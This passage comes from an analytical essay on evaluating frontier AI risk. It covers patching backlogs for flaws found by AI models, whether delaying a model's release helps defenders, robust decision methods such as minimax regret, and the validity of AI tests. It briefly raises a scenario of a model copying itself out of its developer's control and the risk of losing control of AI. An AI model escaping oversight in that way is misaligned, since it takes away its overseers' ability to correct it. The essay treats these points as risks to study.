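The share patched rose from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped.

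These figures are rough. They cover flaws that any Claude model found, and more than half of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But a flaw counts as patched once a repair is available, even if few people have installed it.

The security company VulnCheck (2026) reported a less encouraging figure. About five months into the program, maintainers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. But most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so the percentage reflects slow checking and reporting as well as slow repair.

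Anthropic recognized the problem early. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and that some maintainers had asked for slower reporting. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The open-source figures may therefore understate what the program achieved. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but did not give the total number fixed.

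In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details on the grounds that they would help attackers until users have installed the patches. It does publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the finding, but they can't use it to study the flaw now.

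### Attackers' alternatives and the value of delay

Restricting a model does little good if attackers can already get an equivalent. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI ranked Mythos Preview well above the ordinary GPT-5.5 and thought some people had judged the two equal because they had looked at an early version of Mythos or at benchmarks that were too easy. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

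The answer also depends on the attacker's skill. A source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that older models needed more detailed instructions to do the same things. If so, restricting Mythos Preview would matter more for novices than for experts, who could write those instructions themselves.

An analyst could learn more by running an older or open model on the same software. Suppose it finds 80 serious flaws, and defenders using Mythos Preview have already fixed 40 of them. They have then fixed half of the serious flaws an attacker with the other model would find. If they have fixed only five, attackers have lost little, however many other flaws Mythos Preview found.

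Delay gives defenders time, but its value depends on how fast they work. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws that attackers can exploit only with a new model, and users install repairs for 40 of them a month. After a six-month delay, 760 flaws would remain. A one-year delay would leave 520, as would a six-month delay with repairs installed twice as fast. If nobody installs repairs, a longer delay only postpones the attacks.

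Defenders' actual head start was probably about seven months for at least one kind of attack. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a modestly improved successor to Mythos Preview, in UK AISI's network tests. Those tests do not show whether Kimi is as good at finding flaws in source code, so defenders may have had a longer head start there.

Attackers also respond to the repairs. They can often work out what was wrong by comparing a program before and after a patch, then attack users who have not updated. A rush of patches may protect a bank that installs them overnight but expose a hospital that updates twice a year. A study would therefore need data on when users install patches as well as when maintainers release them.

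Wider access to the model, like a forward air base, has both benefits and risks. More defenders could search their own code, but more attackers might get hold of the model. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three levels of access for security professionals. The intermediate air bases did poorly in the study, which is a reason to check such compromises carefully. A partial release could let the model leak to attackers while still leaving out the volunteers who maintain the most exposed software.

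Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Wohlstetter and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Soviet plans, so they looked for differences between options that were large enough to hold up under any likely assumption. Later analysts developed this approach into formal methods for robust choice. The clearest large difference in the Glasswing data is between 21 reports and three patches a day. Extra money would therefore probably do more good paying people to repair open-source software and help users install the patches than paying for more searching, whether or not Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws.

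## How can an assessment handle uncertainty that cannot be given probabilities?

Officials may have to decide about an AI model while disagreeing over whether a severe outcome has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance. Analysts face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of events, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In the air-base study, Wohlstetter and his colleagues looked for an option that would work whether a Soviet attack was small or large. RAND developed several more systematic techniques for finding such options, and a hypothetical decision shows how they work.

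A government has to decide what to do about a new AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer could release it to everyone now, release it in stages (starting with organizations that will repair their own systems), or withhold it for a year. The table gives the total loss, in billions of dollars, from attacks and forgone benefits. Few attackers make good use of the model in the mild future, and many do in the severe one.

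| Option | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Staged release | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Withhold | 30 | 30 | 30 |

### Four early techniques

The table is a simple contingency analysis, which works out how each option would do in several distinct futures. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) taught Air Force audiences to consider the size and type of an attack, failures in their own forces, variation in the enemy's performance, chance, political change and technological progress. For an AI model, the list might include a safeguard that stops working or a rival's release of an equally capable open-weight model. Kahn and Mann complained that too many studies prepared for only one enemy tactic, when the enemy would look for another weakness once planners had fixed the first.

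In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an uncertain number to see whether the ranking of the options changes. In the moderate future, the estimated loss is 10 from staged release and 20 from immediate release. Staged release would be better even if its true loss were almost twice the estimate.

In an a fortiori analysis, the analyst chooses assumptions that count against the option he favors. An analyst who favors staged release over immediate release could assume that one of the trusted organizations leaks the model, which doubles the loss from staged release in the severe future to 80. That is still less than the loss of 100 from immediate release, so his case against immediate release is stronger than before. His case against withholding is weaker, because the loss from withholding is only 30 in that future. Quade and Boucher's missile analyst used the same technique by judging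 an accurate missile on a measure that gave it little credit for accuracy.

Break-even analysis finds the value at which two options are equally good. Suppose officials agree that the moderate future has a 9 percent chance but disagree about *p*, the chance of the severe one. The expected losses are

release now: 0.09 × 20 + 100*p* = 1.8 + 100*p*

staged release: 5 × (0.91 − *p*) + 0.09 × 10 + 40*p* = 5.45 + 35*p*

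withhold: 30

Immediate and staged release have equal expected losses when 65*p* = 3.65, or *p* ≈ 5.6 percent. Immediate release has the lowest expected loss below that point, staged release has the lowest between there and about 70 percent, and withholding has the lowest above that. An official who puts the probability at 10 percent and a colleague who puts it at 50 percent can therefore both support staged release without settling their disagreement. If their estimates are 1 and 10 percent, they still have to argue about the probability, but only about whether it is above or below 5.6 percent.

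Testing one change at a time can make a recommendation look safe when a combination of changes would reverse it. With an 8 percent chance of the severe future, staged release has a lower expected loss than immediate release. It still does if that chance falls to 6 percent, or if the loss from staged release in the mild future rises from 5 to 6. If both changes happen together, immediate release has the lower expected loss, at 7.8 against 8.4 for staged release.

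Planners can also choose options whose results depend less on what they don't know. In Quade and Boucher's volume, Albert Madansky's chapter on uncertainty lists delaying the decision, gathering more information and keeping options open as a hedge. Kahn and Mann thought the Air Force should develop promising components before it knew how it would use them, since development was much cheaper than buying a whole force. The Navaho cruise missile program, for example, supplied the rocket engines for the first intercontinental ballistic missiles. Staged release is a similar hedge. It does 5 units worse than immediate release in the mild future and 60 units better in the severe one.

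### From a few cases to thousands

Kahn and Mann's teaching example was a war between two sides, each dividing a budget between offense and defense and choosing its tactics. Even this toy problem had 32,400 combinations. They simplified it because they thought working through every combination would be a major task and a rather useless one, since it would do little to train the analyst's intuition.

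Computers later made the calculations easy, but analysts still had to decide what to do with the results. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set out to retake them. Everyone knew roughly what forces each side had, so skeptics at RAND challenged the combat modelers there to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

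In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND proposed handling such uncertainty with exploratory models, which trace what follows from many different sets of assumptions. He distinguished these from models that combine the known facts into a substitute for the real world. No single run of an exploratory model is a forecast, but ten thousand runs may show that a plan fails only when two particular things go wrong together. Planners can then look for evidence about those two things.

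RAND's James Dewar and his colleagues developed assumption-based planning to help the Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners look for a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then ask which of these could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. Staged release, for example, assumes that the first organizations to get the model will repair their systems before everyone else gets it. A government could pay for engineers to make those repairs more likely, track how many have been installed, and prepare to postpone the next stage if the organizations fall behind.

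Lempert, Popper and Bankes combined these ideas in 2003 as robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with analysis that builds on a single best-estimate future. An early example, by Robalino and Lempert, compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. The method has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on what they want, what they could do and what they don't know. The carbon study measured both economic output and emissions, and its model had 30 uncertain inputs.
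2. Analysts generate many plausible futures. Robalino and Lempert searched for futures that differed as much as possible but still reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. They kept 1,611, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.
3. A computer runs every option in every future.
4. Analysts search the results for a short description of where each option fails. For staged release it might be "the model leaks within three months, and fewer than half of users have installed repairs".
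5. The group compares what it would gain and give up with each option, invents a better one if it can, and repeats the process.

The combination of a tax and subsidies did best, partly because both could change as evidence came in. All 1,611 futures fit the past well, so a good fit does little to show which future to expect. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that using many models will help experts, officials and the public talk to each other again. That seems plausible when people disagree about facts, since each can find their own view among the futures, but using many models would help less if people want different things.

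### Regret and other decision rules

Many of these studies compare options by regret, which is the loss from an option minus the loss from the best option in the same future. If *L*(*a*, *f*) is the loss from option *a* in future *f*, then

regret(*a*, *f*) = *L*(*a*, *f*) − min<sub>*b*</sub> *L*(*b*, *f*)

where the minimum is over all the available options *b*. In the invented example, the lowest losses are 0 in the mild future, 10 in the moderate one and 30 in the severe one. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

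| Option | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged release | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged release. The choice is fairly stable. Withholding would become the choice only if the loss from staged release in the severe future rose above 60, because its regret would then exceed 30, the largest regret for withholding.

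Other rules use the same losses differently.

| Rule | Choice | What its user can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Release now or staged release, depending on whether the severe chance is below or above 5.6 percent | The probabilities may be guesses |
| Lowest worst-case loss | Withhold | Everything outside each option's worst future |
| Lowest maximum regret | Staged release | How likely each future is, and losses that no option avoids |
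| Lowest average, with equal weight on each future | Staged release | The answer depends on how the analyst divides up the futures |
| Regret of 10 or less in the most futures | Staged release | How badly an option does in the remaining futures |

The worst-case rule would still favor withholding the model even if the severe future had a one-in-a-million chance, and the country would almost certainly lose 30 billion dollars as a result. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes that rule as often too conservative. Minimax regret also ignores probability, but in this example the mistake would cost the country only 5 billion dollars, which it could have kept by releasing the model at once.

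Regret can also make a terrible future look acceptable. If every option lost another 1,000 in the severe future, the regrets would not change. An official who saw only the regrets might not realize that the country needed an option outside the ones being compared.

Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possible futures. An analyst who split the mild future into fifteen slightly different versions, and gave each the same weight as the moderate and severe futures, would recommend immediate release. Counting the futures in which an option does well has the same weakness. It makes sense to try several rules, and to worry about the choice of rule only if they lead to different recommendations.

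### Forecasts and scenarios for AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the similar-sounding question of when labor would be fully automated, the median date was 2116, 69 years later.

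Nobody can check forecasters' record on AGI until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. They therefore put little weight on specific dates and more on trends in computing power and investment. They recommend using forecasts to pick scenarios worth preparing for, much as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

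They also recommend triggers for reconsidering a plan. Officials should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. For dangerous capabilities, they recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

The usual argument for preparing early is about regret, even when nobody uses the word. If AGI comes early and the government has not prepared, the damage could be enormous. If it comes late, the government has trained some experts and built some testing laboratories too soon. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing early: money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, early rules can favor large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Taken far enough, the argument from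 regret could justify almost any precaution.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues look first for investments that make sense on any timeline, such as technical expertise and better testing. This is sensible, but it mostly settles the easy decisions. A government considering strict safety requirements still has to judge how soon the danger will come, and Sarma and colleagues accept that such measures depend on the timeline. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised. This is a little awkward, because the researchers want forecasters to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

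RAND has published strategies in the same spirit. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps. Taken literally, a no-regret option would have to be the best one in every future, and none of the options in the invented example qualifies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping its later options open, whatever course the technology takes.

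Other methods collect judgments or help people imagine possible futures. In a Delphi study, a method developed at RAND, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used one to ask 24 experts which measures looked most promising. Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works backward. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2024 workshop where twelve participants imagined two pleasant versions of 2045 and used three historical case studies to help describe how the world had got there. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues thought the history helped, but they had not designed the workshop to test that.

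### Pairing imagination with estimates

Scenarios help only with dangers that somebody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of expecting only the kinds of disaster that have already happened. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would keep repeating the process.

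The precedent cited for the AI insurance scheme is terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal program asked American insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a specified wind speed. The insurers had to estimate only what the attack would cost if it happened. Underwriters in the AI scheme would also have to estimate how likely each catastrophe was, which is much harder.

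In the simplest version of the model, catastrophes occur at random, on average *λ* times a year, and each causes an average loss *m*, so the expected yearly loss is *λm*. Suppose the only AI disasters on record happen once every ten years and cost $1 billion each, or $0.1 billion a year. The writers then imagine an attack on the power grid, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $100 billion. This adds $0.5 billion a year, bringing the total to $0.6 billion, six times the estimate based on history alone. If the underwriters' probability is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from $0.15 billion to $5.1 billion.

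Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work as independent teams. This seems wise, because writers might drop their strangest ideas if they had to defend the odds, and underwriters might become attached to a story they had written themselves. The group also wants the stories to describe causes and possible remedies in detail. Detail helps in estimating the damage, but it can make a story seem more likely, even though each added step makes it less likely to happen as told.

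The scheme would produce probabilities, which robust decision making is meant to work without. Analysts could still combine the two by treating each underwriter's estimates as one plausible view and looking for an option that does well under most of them.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Economists have started to look for AI policies that work whatever the value of an unknown quantity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI below a ceiling. To keep a rival from taking the lead, the regulator also promises that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

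In Gan's scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research. Research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times (log<sub>2</sub> 57 ≈ 5.8). At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes about 17 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for it. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the second promise allows another 12, so the developer has 30 months. To keep both promises, it needs safety research to be at least 17/30, or about 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes. If research were only half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the developer could not keep both promises under any policy.

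Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if research is somewhat more productive than this minimum. The developer works only on safety at first, then starts its original schedule late. In this scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so research that would have taken half of the developer's computing power takes only an eighth if it starts a year later. The developer can use much of the rest for more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither figure is a measurement. The 57 percent threshold also depends on the scenario, but it gives the regulator something definite to investigate.

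In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned about its technology or how much risk the company will accept. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. Expanding the technology is irreversible, but both expanding it and waiting can reveal whether it is dangerous.

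In the model, the best guarantee provably comes from a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company. If the company scales up to the cap, the regulator does as well as it could have by steering the technology with what it knew. If the company scales up more slowly, it probably has a reason to wait for more information, and society benefits too because the company is the less cautious of the two. The guarantee covers every possible company in the model, but the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful. The guarantee would not help two regulators who disagreed about that probability.

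### Objections to robust choice

The result can depend on which futures the analyst includes. Someone who wants to withhold the model in the invented example could add a catastrophic future with losses of 1,000 for immediate release, 400 for staged release and 30 for withholding. The largest regret from staged release would jump to 370, and withholding would win. Someone who wants immediate release could instead add a future in which the model quickly helps to cure a new disease, with losses of 0, 80 and 150 in the same order. Immediate release would then win, because its largest regret would still be 70, compared with 80 for staged release and 150 for withholding.

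Analysts who use probabilities have the same problem, since leaving out a future amounts to giving it no chance. But minimax regret makes the problem worse by letting one far-fetched future determine the choice. A break-even calculation can help. If the catastrophe and the mild future were the only possibilities, withholding would have a lower expected loss than staged release only if the catastrophe had at least a 6 percent chance. Officials can then debate whether a probability that high is credible. Publishing the list of futures and letting critics add their own also helps.

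Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the choice between the others. Suppose an official suggests banning the model and disconnecting all critical systems from the internet, with losses of 80, 60 and 0. This plan does badly under the same rule, with a largest regret of 80. But it would lower the best possible loss in the severe future from 30 to 0. The largest regret from staged release would then rise from 10 to 40, while that from withholding would stay at 30. The government would therefore switch from staged release to withholding, even though the losses from both were unchanged.

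The new option reveals a way to avoid the severe loss, so people would have more to regret, as defenders of the rule can point out. But the added regret is a poor reason to switch from staged release to withholding. Analysts should at least check whether removing each losing option changes the winner, and compare the losses as well as the regrets.

Testing for robustness can also become an excuse for delay, because analysts can always run more scenarios and a minister who does not want to act can always ask for them. Quade and Boucher accepted that an analyst often has to give advice before he is ready and will sometimes be wrong.

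The mathematics has no built-in preference for waiting, provided the analyst counts waiting as an option with its own losses. Withholding the model leads to a loss of 30 in the mild future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used minimax regret to choose among climate policies when nobody knew which model of the climate and economy was right, and the method favored faster emissions cuts. AI is a harder case because going slowly can give defenders more time but also keep useful tools from them.

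A plan to "stay flexible" can hide a decision to do nothing, even if it has triggers, unless somebody has agreed what to do when a trigger is met. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI but does not run such an analysis. It also proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Some might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger was met and they did nothing.

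## How far can models and tests be trusted when the real event cannot be observed?

RAND's 1950 bomber study relied partly on a mathematical model of combat between a bomber and an interceptor. Edwin Paxson and his assistant, Edward Quade, calculated that an interceptor in a certain position had a 60 percent chance of shooting the bomber down. An interceptor in roughly the same position during the Second World War had about a 2 percent chance. Watts takes both figures from a 1983 history by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

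An error of this size can reverse a plan. If each bomber meets three interceptors in turn, its chance of surviving is 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 6 percent, using the model's figure, and 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 94 percent, using the wartime figure.

The wartime records were enough to reveal this error, but they could not provide the right figure for the 1950s, when both sides were getting jets and better radar. The best available evidence would have come from mock combat, with real crews flying against each other and instruments recording who saw whom and who got into position to fire.

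Later evidence suggests what such trials might have found. Watts describes 112 air battles in the Vietnam War between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one side lost an aircraft. In 67, the losing crew did not know it was under attack until it was hit, and in another 24 it noticed too late to defend itself. A model that starts with two aircraft already in position leaves out how they got there, which may largely determine the outcome.

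In 1983 the Air Force tested a new long-range missile in about 1,200 simulated battles. The analysts concluded that a pilot's awareness of the other aircraft mattered more than any weapon, though most people had expected the missile to decide the outcome. The opposing pilots had worked out the missile's range from unclassified sources and learned to turn away in time. The simulator was also a model, but its human pilots were trying to win. Watts concedes that such awareness is hard to measure in advance, so knowing that it matters does not give a planner a better number than 60 percent.

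### Precise models of ill-defined problems

In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, Strauch called a problem "squishy" if no mathematical form clearly captures it. An analyst can still write equations for such a problem, and they will look as exact as any others.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, borrowed the term. GAO's *Models, Data, and War* (1980) contrasts two questions. The first is how far an artillery shell will fly. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels

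range = *v*<sup>2</sup>/*g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 412.3 feet per second, the range is one mile, and anyone with a gun can check. The second question is what forces NATO needs in Europe. The answer depends on what counts as winning, whether France fights and how long soldiers hold out, and two competent analysts can build reasonable models that disagree.

Strauch wrote that an analyst can use a model as a surrogate, taking its answer as the answer to the real problem, or as a perspective, a partial view to combine with other knowledge. The formula for the shell works as a surrogate, but Strauch thought most models of squishy problems should be used as perspectives. This advice is sensible, but it includes no rule for when to overrule the model, so an official could accept the results he likes and dismiss the rest as partial views.

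GAO examined four computer models of a war in Europe, one of which needed more than 200,000 items of data. Such models need a rule for when a battle ends, and a common one was the breakpoint, the share of its troops that a unit can lose before it gives up. Suppose an attacker loses 1 percent of its force an hour and gives up at 20 percent, while the defender loses 1.2 percent an hour and gives up at 25 percent. The attacker quits after 20 hours, just before the defender would have quit. If the attacker's breakpoint is 21 percent instead, the defender quits first. GAO warned that a small change to one breakpoint could change a model's policy implications, and that battle records contradicted the idea that units give up at a set level of losses.

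The percentage of troops lost before defeat has varied widely, with no fixed breaking point. Watts cites Robert McQuie's study of 80 defeats in the Second World War and two Arab-Israeli wars, in which half of the failed attacks ended before the attackers had lost 4 percent of their troops, but some units fought to the last man. Enemy maneuver, such as encirclement, explained about 64 percent of the defeats, and losses to enemy fire explained only 12 percent.

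Many models nevertheless treated combat mainly as an exchange of losses. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester had proposed that each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

d*B*/d*t* = −*ρR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*βB*

where *B* and *R* are the sizes of the blue and red forces, and *β* and *ρ* measure how effective their soldiers are. If both are equally effective, *B*<sup>2</sup> − *R*<sup>2</sup> stays constant during the battle. A force of 1,000 that fights 500 to the end therefore has √(1,000<sup>2</sup> − 500<sup>2</sup>), or about 866, soldiers left.

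In 1954 J. H. Engel found that these equations matched the American losses on Iwo Jima very closely. GAO points out that many other studies contradicted the result, and that Engel warned against treating it as proof. A good fit to one battle on a small island was weak evidence that the equations would hold for a war across Germany.

McQuie also compared the sizes of the two sides in 571 battles. Defenders won 36 percent of the time when attackers outnumbered them by about 3.5 or 4 to 1, and only 45 percent of the time when defenders outnumbered the attackers. Numbers may still matter, because generals choose when to attack, and one who attacks a larger force probably has some other advantage, such as surprise. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) found that battle outcomes make sense after an analyst allows for terrain, preparation and training. But the analyst may not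 know these conditions until the battle is over, so the models can be better at explaining battles than at predicting them.

GAO also found that NATO countries' estimates of how fast an army would advance differed by a factor of three to five. An army advancing 200 kilometers would take 20 days at 10 kilometers a day but only four days at 50. The choice of estimate could therefore determine whether an assessment showed American reinforcements arriving in time.

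GAO wanted more historical research and field experiments. One Army experiment with antitank missiles had already shown that a computer model made serious errors about which soldiers could see each other. The Defense Department replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory. GAO's *DOD Simulations* later suggested including a statement about validation with every simulation's results, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

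### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal, who had built and used military models, thought the Pentagon cared too much about faster computers and too little about whether the models were right. In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts, officials asked how small a force could still cover the front. Analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, but the people presenting them did not mention the disagreement at first.

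Some models also led officers to wrong conclusions. War games divided the map into large hexagons and gave each one an average terrain, so players learned that armies could not cross some regions that real armies could cross. Military organizations often accepted a new model because it produced the same answers as the old one in less time.

In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American defense. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, recounts that a magazine reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. The press traced such figures to Pentagon computer models, though the administration would not comment. The estimate became part of the political debate before the war. Actual American losses were under 1,000, but the forecasters may have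 assumed a different campaign, so the comparison is not a clean test of the models.

The Pentagon later gave its analysts standard scenarios and data, which made it harder to hide assumptions that favored a particular weapon. But sharing data can also lead every analyst to make the same mistake. The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019) records Davis's view that the treatment of uncertainty was still "seriously inadequate".

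An unvalidated model can still be useful. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* lists legitimate uses for one and urges analysts to be clear about their purpose. For example, a planner can use such a model to look for assumptions that would ruin a plan, which does not require an accurate forecast.

### What is a division worth?

In the 1970s the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency tried to express a division's strength as a single number. Its analysts scored each weapon against a standard weapon of the same type, then multiplied that score by the number of weapons and by a weight for the type. Watts gives the calculation for a typical American division of the period.

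| Type of weapon | Number | Number adjusted for quality | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |
| Four other types | | | | 28,444 |
| Whole division | | | | 122,696 |

The total has six digits, but the weights were expert opinions collected in Delphi studies, and some of the quality scores rested on similar judgments. The formula for a personnel carrier used percentages that nobody had measured in combat: 30 percent of the score for firepower, 30 for mobility, 15 for survivability and 25 for the number of troops it could carry.

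Adding the scores also implies that any weapon can replace any other. The division's artillery is worth 9,468 points and each personnel carrier 30, so trading all 93 guns and rocket launchers for 316 more carriers would slightly raise the division's score, though no general would make that trade.

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for comparing American and rival forces, found such scores useful for following long-term trends but not for predicting who would win. Davis and Blumenthal complained that analysts used them for the wrong purpose, to compare the cost-effectiveness of different kinds of divisions. Light infantry always did badly in these comparisons, although it could be a good buy for difficult terrain. The director of the agency that had developed the scores wrote in 1992 that nobody knew what they meant.

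### The pitfalls that analysts listed

RAND's analysts had been warning each other about such mistakes since the 1950s. Kahn and Mann listed ten common pitfalls in 1957. They also observed, in a passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria, that someone can be good at drawing conclusions from assumptions but very bad at choosing them. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stresses that the question matters and the model does not. *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1966) separates difficulties that come with the problem, such as choosing a measure of effectiveness, from those the analyst introduces, such as bias.

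*Pitfalls of Analysis*, a collection by Majone and Quade (1980), gives the fullest account of these pitfalls. Majone defines a pitfall as an error of reasoning plausible enough that people often make it. Trusting an elegant formula over the combat record is a pitfall, whereas a wrong number is only a mistake. The examples in the table are illustrative, though several of the military ones come from Davis and Blumenthal.

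| Pitfall | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning from poor assumptions (Kahn and Mann) | Calculating a 60 percent kill rate from an idealized duel | Predicting break-ins from an attack on a network that nobody defends |
| Putting the model before the question (RAND) | Refining a model of defense when the president is considering an attack | Adding harder puzzles to a benchmark when the worry is unsupervised behavior |
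| Measuring what is easy to measure (Majone and Quade) | Judging who won a battle by counting casualties | Counting correct biology answers when the worry is finished laboratory work |
| Leaving out what is hard to quantify (Quade) | Ignoring surprise | Ignoring how hospital staff would respond to an attack |
| The analyst's own bias (Quade) | Accepting a model because it makes one's own service look good | Trusting a test because the product is ready to sell |
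| Looking only at the average (Majone and Quade) | Giving a whole region the same terrain | Missing a few dangerous successes in a low overall score |

Such lists of possible errors are easier to agree with than to use, because they don't show whether a particular study contains those errors or how large they are. Quade, who did more than anyone to publicize the lists, had helped build the air-combat model.

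### What can go wrong with an AI test

AI testers run the real model, but they still simplify its tasks and surroundings, and someone has to infer from the test what would happen outside the laboratory.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Biology problems on a computer may be a valid test of knowledge, but the laboratory trial with novices suggests that they are a much less valid test of whether someone can make something dangerous.

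A model can also do well because it saw the questions during training. If it has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would solve a share *a* of the rest, its score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A model that can solve 40 percent of new questions and has memorized a quarter of the test will score 55 percent. Hugh Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing more than 1,000 new questions to match a popular public set. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Public questions therefore do not always inflate a score, but testers can't tell whether they have without writing new ones.

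Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a single attempt would fail 90 percent of the time. Ten attempts would all fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and a tester would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Better tools or a larger budget could raise the rate. So although one success shows that a model can do a task, failures show only that it did not do so with the tools and budget it had.

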